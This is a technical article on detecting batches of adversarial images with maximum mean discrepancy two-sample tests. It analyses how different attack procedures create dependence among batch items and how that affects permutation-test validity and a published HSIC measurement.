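# Dependent adversarial batches and two-sample tests based on maximum mean discrepancy

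## Detecting adversarial inputs by testing a whole batch

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. For example, a network may label an altered photograph of a truck as a frog, though a person still sees a truck. Many defences examine incoming inputs one at a time. Since 2017, some researchers have tested inputs in batches instead. The defender compares a batch with a trusted sample of clean data (unaltered inputs from the distribution the classifier was built for) and runs a statistical test of whether the two come from the same distribution. The usual measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that can be computed from pairwise similarities between inputs alone. The standard theory of these tests assumes that every item in a sample is drawn independently. An attacker's batch need not satisfy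 this assumption, since it could contain, for example, twenty adversarial examples made from the same photograph.

### The attacks

Take a classifier $f$ and a clean image $x$, the source image, with true label $c$. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\zeta$ that makes the classifier's loss $L(f(x+\zeta), c)$, a measure of how wrong its answer is, as large as possible while the size of $\zeta$ stays within a budget $\epsilon$. If size means the largest change to any pixel value, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Five attacks recur in the literature on batch detection:

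- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point within the budget and takes many smaller steps of the same kind.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label of the attacker's choosing.
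- AutoAttack runs four attacks, three of which use the classifier's gradients. Researchers often use it to measure robustness.
- Square is a black-box attack: the attacker needs only the scores that the classifier returns, and neither its weights nor its gradients.

### The test and its verdict

The defender holds a reference sample of $n$ clean inputs from a distribution $P$ and receives a batch of $m$ inputs from some distribution $Q$. The null hypothesis is that $P = Q$. A test computes one number, the test statistic, from the two samples and rejects the null hypothesis if that number exceeds a threshold. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how an operator would keep a queue of recent queries and test each window as it fills, without knowing what share of the window is adversarial. After a rejection, the operator can throttle the source, switch on a defence that uses more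 resources, or send the traffic to a human.

A type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, which here means a false alarm on a clean batch. The level of a test, usually 0.05, is the maximum allowed rate of such errors. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, which here is the detection rate.

Given the right sampling assumptions, a test can hold its level for every clean distribution and every batch size, but no test can guarantee high power against every $Q$ at a fixed batch size. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) show this in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. They draw $m^2$ items from $P$ and define $Q$ as the uniform distribution over those items. A batch of $m$ draws from $Q$ contains no repeats more often than not, and a batch without repeats has the same distribution as a batch from $P$. A claim about power therefore applies only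 to particular attacks at a particular batch size.

A rejection applies to the batch as a whole. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, compare it to an alarm from an intrusion detection system. The defender learns that something got in, but not which inputs the attacker manipulated. A single input is only one draw, which is not enough to estimate a distribution. Zhou and colleagues split their detector's statistics into contributions from each input, so the defender can rank inputs for closer inspection, but the guarantee on false alarms still covers only the batch.

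A rejection does not prove an attack, because the test only checks whether $P$ and $Q$ are the same distribution. A new camera or a change of season can also make $Q$ differ from $P$. Grosse and colleagues measured the MMD between original images of handwritten digits and several comparison sets. It was 0.105 for unmodified images, 0.603 for images perturbed by FGSM at its larger setting, and 1.021 for images with an ordinary Gaussian blur.

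A failure to reject is even weaker evidence, because an attacker can mix clean images into the batch. Zhou and colleagues ran an MMD-based detector on batches of 50 images. It rejected 83% of batches that consisted entirely of PGD examples, 34% when 40% of the images were clean, and 5% when 80% were clean. A test at level 0.05 can reject about 5% of clean batches, so the detector was effectively unable to detect ten adversarial images in a batch of 50.

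### Independence and identical distribution

IID (independent and identically distributed) combines two conditions, and a batch can meet either one without the other. Items are identically distributed if each of them, looked at alone, follows the same distribution. They are independent if knowing some of them tells you nothing about the rest. Suppose someone draws one clean photograph at random and submits it fifty times. Each item in that batch has distribution $P$, because it is a randomly drawn clean photograph, but the items are completely dependent, since seeing one reveals the other forty-nine. A batch is independent but not identically distributed if its first half always comes from a daytime camera, its second half always comes from a night camera, and there is no link between the pictures.

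The equation $P = Q$ concerns only the distribution of single items. Independence is a separate assumption, which Gretton and colleagues make by stating their two-sample problem for observations that are IID within each sample. The permutation test below depends on a weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that reordering the items doesn't change their joint distribution. IID items are always exchangeable. The fifty copies of one photograph are exchangeable among themselves, but the combined set of reference sample and copies is not, because if a reference image were swapped with a copy, the fifty images in the batch would no longer all be identical.

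### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel $k(a,b)$ gives the similarity of two inputs as a number. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and its bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how fast it falls. Behind each kernel lies a map $\varphi$ that sends inputs into a space, often of infinite dimension, in which $k(a,b)$ is the inner product of $\varphi(a)$ and $\varphi(b)$. Averaging $\varphi$ over all of $P$ gives one point in that space, the kernel mean $\mu_P$. The MMD is the distance between the kernel means of the two distributions, and squaring it turns it into averages of similarities:

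$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if $P = Q$. With some other kernels, it can be zero even when $P$ and $Q$ differ. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, gives zero whenever $P$ and $Q$ have the same mean and variance.

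With samples in hand, the defender replaces each expectation by an average over pairs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

The sums skip the similarity of each item with itself, which would push the estimate upwards. (A biased version keeps those terms.) Over repeated IID sampling, the estimate averages to the true squared MMD, so for a clean batch it scatters around zero and is often negative. The average of $k(y_i,y_j)$ over a batch is an unbiased estimate of $\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')$ because $y_i$ and $y_j$ are drawn independently from $Q$.

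As a toy example, suppose the inputs are numbers and the kernel is $k(a,b) = 2^{-|a-b|}$, so that similarity halves with each unit of distance. The reference sample is {0, 1, 2} and the batch is {4, 5, 6}. The three pairs within the reference sample have similarities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which average 0.4167, and the average within the batch is the same. The nine pairs across the samples have similarities from 1/4 (for 2 and 4) down to 1/64 (for 0 and 6), which average 0.0851. The estimate is therefore 0.4167 + 0.4167 − 2 × 0.0851 = 0.663.

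### The permutation test

Whether 0.663 is large depends on how the estimate behaves for clean batches, and that depends on $P$, which the defender does not know. Gretton and colleagues derive thresholds that hold for any IID data, but these are very cautious. For 100 inputs on each side, a kernel that ranges from 0 to 1, and a level of 0.05, one of them requires a (biased) MMD estimate of about 0.49 on a scale that ends at 1.41. Detectors more often use a permutation test, which builds the threshold out of the data themselves:

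1. Compute the statistic on the actual samples and call it $T_0$.
2. Pool all $n+m$ items, shuffle them, treat the first $n$ as the reference sample and the other $m$ as the batch, and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat the shuffle $R$ times to get $T_1, \dots, T_R$.
4. Count how many of the shuffled values are at least as large as $T_0$, add one for the actual arrangement, and divide by $R+1$. This is the p-value. Reject the null hypothesis if it is no larger than the level $\alpha$.

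In the toy case there are only 20 ways to split the six numbers into a reference sample and a batch of three, few enough to try them all. The test statistic is 0.663 for the actual split and its mirror image, and between −0.274 and 0.064 for the other eighteen. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so the test does not reject at 0.05 even though the samples look very different. This is the smallest p-value possible with three items on each side. Four on each side allow 70 splits, which lowers the minimum to 2/70, or about 0.029.

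The procedure is appealing because it keeps its level exactly, at any sample size and for any statistic. Zhou and colleagues prove this for their detector. Let $Z$ be the pooled items in their actual order and $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_R$ the random shuffles, so that $T_0 = T(Z)$ and $T_r = T(\pi_r Z)$. If the null hypothesis is true and all the items are IID, then $Z$ is exchangeable, so a further random shuffle $\sigma$ doesn't change its joint distribution, and we can replace $Z$ with $\sigma Z$ throughout. The $R+1$ statistics then come from the orderings $\sigma, \pi_1\sigma, \dots, \pi_R\sigma$, which are independent and uniformly random orderings of the same items.

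These $R+1$ values are exchangeable, so, leaving ties aside, $T_0$ is equally likely to have any rank among them. The test rejects only if $T_0$ is among the top $\lfloor\alpha(R+1)\rfloor$, which has probability $\lfloor\alpha(R+1)\rfloor/(R+1)$, at most $\alpha$. With 999 shuffles and a level of 0.05, the probability is exactly $50/1000 = 0.05$. Ties count against rejection, so they can only lower the false alarm rate.

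The first step of the proof requires the pooled sample to be exchangeable, and no later step removes the need for this assumption. The proof does not depend on the shape of $P$, the choice of kernel or the batch size.

### The first trials

In February 2017, Grosse and colleagues proposed using the MMD test to detect batches of adversarial inputs. They reasoned that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, since otherwise the classifier would get them right. They also reasoned that a consistent test will find any difference given enough inputs. This is plausible, but it leaves open how many inputs are enough.

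The experiments used three datasets: MNIST (images of handwritten digits), DREBIN (Android applications, including malware) and a medical set of microRNA measurements with five features per sample. The test used a Gaussian kernel, the biased estimate of the MMD, 10,000 rounds of resampling and a threshold of 0.05. Besides FGSM, the attacks included the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which alters influential features one at a time, and two attacks on simpler classifiers, the support vector machine and the decision tree. A batch size counted as sufficient for "confident" detection only if all 200 repetitions of the test rejected the null hypothesis.

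| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | Support vector machine attack | Decision tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | not detected with 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | no result | 50 |

On clean data the test accepted the null hypothesis about 95% of the time, as a level of 0.05 requires. It failed only on the decision tree attack, which changes a single pixel of an MNIST digit on average and produced an MMD (0.1) no larger than the clean baseline of 0.105. On the digits, detection varied with how far an attack moved the pixels. When they measured the MMD, Grosse and colleagues drew their images at random from a pool of 60,000. They remark that an image and its altered counterpart would rarely land in the same batch, so their sampling kept one obvious source of dependence small.

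A few months later, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers, including the MMD test, and evaded all ten. They first confirmed that the MMD test accepted two random samples of clean test images. Then they generated targeted adversarial examples with their own attack, without tailoring it to the detector or assuming that the attacker knew one existed. This was enough to evade the test, which did not reject with 100 images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it did not reject even with 10,000 adversarial images, one for every image in the test set.

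Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works, which probably explains much of the MMD test's failure to detect it. In their experiments on undefended networks, the average adversarial example lay at a Euclidean distance of 2.05 from its source image on MNIST and only 0.169 on CIFAR-10, so a kernel that compares raw pixels had little difference to detect. They concluded that because the MMD test is among the most powerful of its kind, statistical tests will not detect adversarial examples "without significant modification". Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion, because they report p-values above 0.05 for one test design and no rejection rates over repeated batches, and a failure to reject never shows that two distributions are equal.

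Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, took up the modification. They reran the test on CIFAR-10 against the five attacks listed above and a sixth, the basic iterative method, and it failed again. They blamed three things:

- The Gaussian kernel is weak on images, because it weighs all regions of the input space alike instead of concentrating on those where the two distributions differ.
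- Earlier users had not tuned the kernel's bandwidth for power.
- Adversarial data are probably not IID, since nobody knows how the attacker produced them, and the permutation test is valid only for IID data.

For the first two, they switched to a tuned kernel on semantic features (the activations of a late layer of the classifier), and for the third, they replaced the permutations with the wild bootstrap, a resampling method for dependent data.

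Two of the items on that list, a weak kernel and an untuned bandwidth, lower a test's power, and Carlini and Wagner observed low power. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the third item, dependence, raises the type I error rate above the nominal level, so the test rejects too often. That may be a serious fault in a detector, but it cannot explain why the 2017 test failed to detect 10,000 adversarial images.

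## How an adversarial batch departs from independent sampling

The items in an adversarial batch are dependent only if the attacker's procedure links one item to another, and the simplest procedure does not. Gao and colleagues doubted the IID assumption because the defender does not know how the attacker produced the batch, but this ignorance does not make the items dependent.

### One attack on each image

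Suppose the attacker draws the source images $X_1,\dots,X_m$, with their labels, IID from $P$. He attacks each of them once, against a fixed classifier $f$ whose training data did not include them. Let $U_i$ stand for the random numbers that the attack uses on image $i$, such as the random starting point of PGD, with fresh numbers for every image. Each adversarial example is then the same function of its own ingredients, $Y_i = A_f(X_i,U_i)$. For any sets of images $B_1,\dots,B_m$,

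$$\begin{aligned}\Pr(Y_1\in B_1,\dots,Y_m\in B_m) &= \prod_{i}\Pr\big(A_f(X_i,U_i)\in B_i\big)\\ &= \prod_{i} Q_f(B_i)\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the pairs $(X_i,U_i)$ are independent of each other, and the second because they all have the same distribution. $Q_f$ is the distribution of a single adversarial example against $f$. The batch is an IID sample from $Q_f$, which is the case the standard theory of two-sample tests covers.

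This argument holds for an attack $A_f$ of any strength, as long as it works on one image at a time. $A_f$ can be a single FGSM step or a Carlini-Wagner search with thousands of steps, and it can take a detector into account.

The argument holds $f$ fixed, and this choice can affect whether examples count as independent. Training is random, so a different seed would give a different classifier. Averaged over many training runs, adversarial examples against the same classifier are dependent, because each carries some information about $f$. But a defender runs one particular classifier, so the relevant probabilities are those with $f$ fixed.

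### Selection and mixtures

Experimenters often discard items. Some attack only images that the classifier labels correctly, as Gao and colleagues did with the CIFAR-10 test set, and some keep only the attacks that succeed. If the decision to keep an item depends on that item alone, the remaining items are still IID and follow $Q_f$ conditional on passing the filter.

The source images, however, no longer follow $P$. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy, $P_+$ the distribution of clean images it gets right and $P_-$ the distribution of those it gets wrong. Since $P = aP_+ + (1-a)P_-$, the kernel means combine in the same proportions, and

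$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,P_+) = (1-a)\,\mathrm{MMD}(P_-,P_+)$$

If a classifier is 93% accurate, the distribution of correctly classified images lies at a distance from $P$ that is 7% of the distance between the distributions of correctly and incorrectly classified images. This difference exists before any image is altered, so it confounds detection experiments. Given enough images, a test could reject a batch of clean, correctly classified images, and part of a measured detection rate may come from selecting only correctly classified source images. An experimenter can remove the effect by filtering the reference sample in the same way, but a defender cannot filter live traffic this way without knowing the true labels.

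Selection creates dependence if it ranks items against each other. When an attacker makes 500 adversarial examples and submits the 50 with the highest loss, whether each example is submitted depends on the losses of the other 499.

Mixing clean and adversarial inputs weakens the signal but need not violate independence. If each item is adversarial with probability $\pi$, regardless of the others, the batch is IID from $(1-\pi)P+\pi Q$. The kernel mean of this mixture differs from that of $P$ by $\pi(\mu_Q-\mu_P)$, so the squared MMD is proportional to $\pi^2$. At $\pi = 0.2$, the share at which the MMD-based detector tested by Zhou and colleagues failed, the squared MMD is 4% of its value for a purely adversarial batch.

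Fixing the number of adversarial items in a batch is slightly different from fixing the probability that each item is adversarial. If exactly 20 of 50 items are adversarial, in random order, learning that one item is adversarial lowers the probability that the next one is adversarial from 20/50 to 19/49. The items are exchangeable but have a weak negative dependence.

### Clusters from one source image

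Independence clearly fails when several items come from the same source image. An attacker can restart PGD on one photograph, obtain a different adversarial example from each random start, and submit them all. A black-box attack produces near-copies simply by running. Square, for example, proposes a random change, sends the altered image to the classifier, keeps the change if it brings the attack closer to success, and tries again. Because each proposal is a query, the defender can receive many versions of one photograph before the attack succeeds.

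Two restarts, $Y_1 = A_f(X,U_1)$ and $Y_2 = A_f(X,U_2)$, are identically distributed because each has marginal distribution $Q_f$, but they are not independent because they share the source $X$.

If a pixel's value has a standard deviation of 0.25 across images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each restart adds or subtracts 8/255 at random, the source contributes a variance of 0.0625 and the perturbation about 0.001. The correlation at that pixel between two restarts from the same photograph is then 0.0625/0.0635, or 0.98. Items from different photographs have a correlation of zero. The correlation within a cluster may well be lower in semantic features, since attacks change a network's late activations much more than its input pixels.

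Successive queries of a black-box attack are also not identically distributed, because the early queries are close to the clean photograph and later ones contain all the changes the attack has kept so far.

Clustered items in their original order are not exchangeable, because neighbours are more likely than distant items to share a source. Shuffling the batch makes the items exchangeable but not independent. In a shuffled batch of 50 items with ten clusters of five, the items at any two positions have a 4/49 chance (about 8%) of sharing a source.

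### Bursts in a stream

The order of a live stream contains information that a shuffled batch lacks. An attacker may send a burst of queries about one photograph before moving on to the next. Consecutive inputs can also be related in clean traffic, for example when a camera sends successive frames of a street. Frames taken a second apart are nearly identical but may have little in common with frames from another day.

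Statisticians call a sequence mixing if items far apart in it become nearly independent. One common version of the definition compares any event $A$ that depends only on the items up to time $t$ with any event $B$ that depends only on the items from time $t+\tau$ onwards:

$$\alpha(\tau) = \sup_{t,A,B}\,\big|\Pr(A\cap B)-\Pr(A)\Pr(B)\big|$$

The sequence is mixing if $\alpha(\tau)$ falls to zero as the gap $\tau$ grows. If an attacker picks photographs independently and sends $r$ queries for each, $\alpha(\tau)$ is exactly zero once $\tau\ge r$, so unshuffled clusters of limited size form a mixing sequence. Shuffling removes this property because distance in the queue no longer indicates which items belong together. This matters for the wild bootstrap of Gao and colleagues, which relies on mixing.

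A mixing sequence need not be identically distributed. If an attack always starts at midnight, the items after midnight have a different distribution from those before it, but if the attack starts at a random time, every position in the queue can have the same distribution.

Monitoring can also add dependence. Zhou and colleagues mention sliding windows as one way to test a stream. Overlapping windows share many queries, so the results of consecutive tests are dependent even if the queries are IID. Each individual test keeps its false-alarm rate, but false alarms tend to occur in runs.

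### Causes common to the whole batch

An attacker can also compute a single perturbation $\delta$ that fools the classifier on many images and add it to every image in the batch. The adversarial images are then $Y_i = X_i+\delta$, where the attacker draws $\delta$ once per batch, independently of the source images $X_i$.

These items are exchangeable. Reordering them only reorders the $X_i$, which are IID and independent of $\delta$, so the joint distribution stays the same. They are not independent, because at any pixel and for any two different items

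$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_i,Y_j) = \mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j)+\mathrm{Var}(\delta) = \mathrm{Var}(\delta)$$

which is positive unless $\delta$ is constant at that pixel. With the pixel from the earlier example and a $\delta$ of plus or minus 8/255, the correlation is 0.001/0.0635, or about 0.016. That is tiny next to the 0.98 within a cluster. But it applies to every pair in the batch, and it is as large between the first and the last item as between neighbours. Such a sequence is not mixing.

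For a given $\delta$, however, the batch is IID from the distribution of $X+\delta$, by the argument for single attacks. If an attacker reuses a pattern he computed last month, the detection rate against that pattern is therefore a detection rate on IID data. The items are dependent only when one averages over the patterns he might have used. If the attacker instead computes $\delta$ from the images in the batch, the items remain dependent even when $\delta$ is held fixed, because $\delta$ depends on all of them.

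Attacks on training images have the same structure, with the classifier $f$ in the role of $\delta$. Because $f$ depends on all its training images, the sources are no longer IID when $f$ is held fixed. The dependence between two particular items is probably weak, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and any one of them usually has little influence on the trained classifier.

The change in distribution is probably larger. A classifier fits its training images better than new ones, and its activations on the two can differ even without an attack. Clean training images follow $P$ in pixels, but their semantic features need not match those of a reference sample of new images.

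In the last case, the attacker optimises the whole batch together, for instance to keep the test statistic small, so each perturbation depends on all the source images. This dependence can be negative. If the features of one image drift in some direction, the attacker can push those of another the opposite way, so that the batch ends up closer to $P$ than a random sample would be. However, the correlation between any two of $m$ exchangeable numbers cannot be lower than $-1/(m-1)$, which is reached when the numbers always add up to zero.

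| Procedure | Identically distributed? | Independent? | Kind of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack per IID source image | yes | yes | none |
| Selection of each item on its own merits | yes | yes | none |
| Each item adversarial with a fixed probability | yes | yes | none |
| Restarts on one source image | yes | no | clusters |
| Successive black-box queries | no | no | clusters |
| Bursts in a stream | only if their timing is random | no | sequence that mixes |
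| One random perturbation for the whole batch | yes | no | common cause |
| Attacks on training images | yes | no, but probably weak | common cause |
| Joint optimisation of the batch | yes, after shuffling | no | common cause |

### An attempt to measure the dependence

To try to show dependence in data, Gao and colleagues built two sets from CIFAR-10, on which they also measured false-alarm rates. "Non-IID (a)" consists of FGSM examples made from training images, so the same classifier influenced every item. For "Non-IID (b)", they ran the Square attack four times on each test image, which gives clusters of four examples from the same image.

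Their dependence score was the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which applies to paired observations $(x_i,y_i)$. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues (2008), in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, used it, for example, to test whether English passages from the Canadian parliament's records depend on the French passages paired with them. HSIC is the squared MMD between the distribution of the actual pairs and the distribution that would result if $x$ and $y$ came from separate, independent draws. With a kernel $k$ for the first member of a pair and a kernel $l$ for the second, and with primes for independent copies,

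$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')\,l(y,y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')\;\mathbb{E}\,l(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_{x'}k(x,x')\;\mathbb{E}_{y'}l(y,y')\big]$$

For suitable kernels, including the Gaussian, this is zero if and only if $x$ and $y$ are independent.

Gao and colleagues drew two disjoint subsets of 500 images at random from a set and computed HSIC between them, using the same kernel bandwidths throughout. The score rose with the perturbation budget, from 2.19 for clean images to about 2.48 for Non-IID (a) and 2.50 for Non-IID (b), in the units of their table. They interpreted the rise as a sign of dependence. Repeating the measurement would take some extra work, because the instructions for their code, *Semantic-Aware Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test*, describe generators for four attacks but none for Square, and no script for HSIC.

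### The bias of the score

The rise has another possible explanation. The bias formula below comes from the HSIC literature, but its application to these scores is new and unpublished.

The estimator in this experiment is the plug-in version, which replaces every expectation by an average over the sample:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_b = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k_{ij}l_{ij} + \frac{1}{m^4}\sum_{i,j,q,r}k_{ij}l_{qr} - \frac{2}{m^3}\sum_{i,j,q}k_{ij}l_{iq}$$

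Here $k_{ij}$ is short for $k(x_i,x_j)$ and $l_{ij}$ for $l(y_i,y_j)$. Like the biased estimate of the MMD, this estimate includes the similarity of each image to itself, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel.

Now suppose that the pairs are IID and that $x$ and $y$ are independent, so that the true HSIC is zero. Let $\kappa$ be the expected similarity of two independent draws of $x$, and $\lambda$ the same for $y$. In the first sum, a share $1/m$ of the terms has $i=j$ and equals 1, and the others average to $\kappa\lambda$. The second sum is the average of all $k_{ij}$ times the average of all $l_{qr}$. Its expectation is $ab$, with $a = \frac1m+(1-\frac1m)\kappa$ and $b = \frac1m+(1-\frac1m)\lambda$. The third sum, without its factor of 2, has the same expectation. Therefore

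$$\mathbb{E}\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_b = \frac1m+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\kappa\lambda - ab = \frac{m-1}{m^2}\,(1-\kappa)(1-\lambda)$$

All of this is bias. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues give the same expression with $1/m$ in place of $(m-1)/m^2$, a difference of 0.2% at $m=500$. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) also gives a bias of order $1/m$.

The factor $1-\kappa$ measures how spread out the data are. It is 0 if all images are identical and approaches 1 if they are all far apart relative to the bandwidth. Zhou and colleagues use this quantity in their detector and call it variance. When they computed it on semantic features, it was markedly higher for adversarial batches than for clean ones.

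A case with two pairs shows the effect. With the kernel $2^{-|a-b|}$ and both subsets equal to {0, 1}, the average similarity of different items is 1/2, and the plug-in estimate is ¼ × ½ × ½ = 0.0625. Swapping the partners gives the same value, so the estimate cannot reflect any dependence. Changing both subsets to {0, 2} more than doubles the estimate, to ¼ × ¾ × ¾ ≈ 0.14, only because the numbers are further apart.

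### Could spread alone produce the rise?

Clean images drawn IID have a true HSIC of zero, so the clean score of 2.19 should be all bias. The two subsets in each measurement come from the same set, so the bias is proportional to the square of the spread $1-\kappa$. Bias alone would therefore raise the score from 2.19 to 2.48 if the spread grew by a factor of $\sqrt{2.48/2.19} \approx 1.064$, or about 6%, and to 2.50 if it grew by a factor of 1.068, or about 7%.

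With a kernel on raw pixels, spread could explain the whole rise at an attack budget of about 16/255, but only around a quarter of it at 8/255. This estimate assumes that each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25 and that the attack shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ up or down, independently of the image and of the other perturbations. The mean squared distance between two images then grows by a factor of $1+(\epsilon/0.25)^2$, an increase of 1.6% at $\epsilon=8/255$ and 6.3% at $\epsilon=16/255$. With a wide bandwidth, $1-\kappa$ grows in nearly the same proportion. On semantic features, a smaller budget could be enough. The bandwidth also matters, as Schrab (2025) stresses in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies* for such estimates in general.

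The scores of Gao and colleagues grow roughly with $\epsilon^2$, which fits this account, because the calculation predicts that the bias grows this way as long as the perturbations are small. The two sets also end up with nearly the same score, although only one consists of clusters.

There is a stronger argument, which concerns the pairing. HSIC detects dependence between the partners in a pair. If someone draws two subsets at random, the fifth image of one subset is the partner of the fifth image of the other only by accident, and any other pairing was equally likely. Averaged over all possible pairings, the plug-in estimate is exactly

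$$\frac{m-1}{m^2}\,\widehat V_A\,\widehat V_B$$

where $\widehat V_A$ and $\widehat V_B$ are one minus the average similarity between different images in each subset. This is an algebraic identity, and it holds however strongly the images depend on each other. With random pairing, the expected score thus reflects the spread of the images and nothing else.

The clusters in Non-IID (b) illustrate why. With 9,000 source images, for example, the set would have 36,000 items, and each item would have three siblings from the same source image. A sample of 500 random pairs would contain about 0.04 sibling pairs on average (500 × 3/35,999), so nearly every measurement would contain none. In Non-IID (a), the common cause is a single classifier, which cannot vary with anything because it is the same for all 500 pairs.

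The rise is therefore poor evidence of dependence, though it may be good evidence that the attacks spread the data out. Non-IID (b) is still dependent by construction. For Non-IID (a), the score does not show how strong the dependence is.

A direct check would be to attack each test image once with FGSM, which gives IID data by the argument for single attacks, and compute the same score. If the score also rises on these data, the rise does not indicate dependence.

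*Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing* (2016) points out that the plug-in estimator is convenient for testing because the null distribution has the same bias as the estimate. The bias becomes a problem when one compares raw scores between datasets with different spreads. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues also give an unbiased estimator, which leaves out the terms with repeated indices and averages to zero under independence. But with random pairs, it too would miss the dependence in these sets.

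To detect the dependence, a measurement has to pair items according to the suspected link. For Non-IID (b), $x$ would be the output of the first Square run on an image and $y$ the output of the second run on the same image, with one pair per image. Shuffling the $y$'s many times would show what scores to expect without dependence. If the suspected link is a common cause, each pair has to come from a different realisation of that cause. Generating a new shared perturbation for every pair is feasible, but Non-IID (a) would require training a new classifier for every pair, or 500 training runs for one estimate at the sample size Gao and colleagues used.

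## Why the permutation threshold is wrong for a dependent batch

The proof that a permutation test keeps its level requires an exchangeable pooled sample, and a clustered batch violates that requirement. Some permutation tests remain valid in large samples without exchangeability. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) lists several by Romano and Tirlea for stationary, mixing series, including one that tests whether a regression coefficient is zero. Such a test works if the shuffled statistic has the same distribution as the actual one in large samples. For the MMD, the two distributions differ, and the difference can be calculated.

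Suppose a user photographs random scenes and uploads four shots of each. Each shot on its own is a random clean photograph, so $Q = P$ and any alarm is a false alarm. The reference sample is IID, but the uploaded batch is not, because the four shots of a scene are nearly identical.

Four nearly identical shots always carry the same label, so the labels "reference" and "batch" are not exchangeable here, unlike those of the IID samples in *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026).

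### The null distribution for IID samples

It helps to centre the kernel by subtracting the kernel mean from both of its arguments:

$$\tilde k(a,b) = \langle \varphi(a)-\mu_P,\ \varphi(b)-\mu_P\rangle$$

Replacing $k$ with the centred kernel $\tilde k$ leaves the MMD estimate unchanged, because the extra terms cancel between the estimate's three averages. Under $\tilde k$, the expected similarity of any fixed item $a$ to a random draw $x$ from $P$ is zero.

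The unbiased estimate averages to exactly zero for a clean IID batch. *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* (2026) derives this result for a version of the statistic that compares a window of data with a known distribution.

The estimate also varies less than an ordinary average. An average of $m$ independent numbers has a standard deviation of order $1/\sqrt m$, because each number affects it separately. In this estimate, the effect of a single item averages out to zero and only the effects of pairs remain, so the standard deviation is of order $1/m$. Statisticians call such an estimate degenerate. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) confirms that its variance is of order $1/m^2$ when the two kernel means are equal.

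To see the whole distribution, multiply the estimate by $m$ and split the centred kernel into separate features:

$$\tilde k(a,b) = \sum_j \lambda_j\,\psi_j(a)\,\psi_j(b)$$

Each $\psi_j$ assigns a number to an image, and $\lambda_j$ is the weight that the kernel gives to this feature. Under $P$ the features have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. For two samples of $m$ items each, let $A_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_i \psi_j(x_i)$ be the scaled sum of a feature over the reference sample and $B_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_i \psi_j(y_i)$ the same for the batch. Substituting these into the estimate gives, for large $m$,

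$$m\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 \approx \sum_j \lambda_j\big[(A_j-B_j)^2-2\big]$$

The 2 is there because the estimate leaves out each item's similarity to itself, which removes about 1 per feature from each sample.

If the data are IID, the central limit theorem makes $A_j$ and $B_j$ independent standard normal variables. Their difference $z_j$ has variance 2, and the limit is

$$m\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 \to \sum_j \lambda_j\,(z_j^2-2)$$

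*Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) gives the limit in this form. Each $z_j^2$ is twice a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom and has mean 2, so the limit is a weighted sum of centred chi-squared variables. Chatterjee (2025) notes in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* that the weights depend on the unknown distribution $P$.

### What dependence changes

If the batch is dependent, $A_j$ is still a standard normal variable, but the variance of $B_j$ now includes the covariances between items:

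$$D_j = \mathrm{Var}(B_j) = \frac1m\sum_{i,i'}\mathrm{Cov}\big(\psi_j(y_i),\psi_j(y_{i'})\big)$$

In clusters of $s$ items, each item has covariance 1 with itself and covariance $r_j$ with each of its $s-1$ siblings, so $D_j = 1+(s-1)r_j$. $D_j$ is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a sample mean. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014) explains its method using the time-series counterpart, the sum of the covariances at all time lags.

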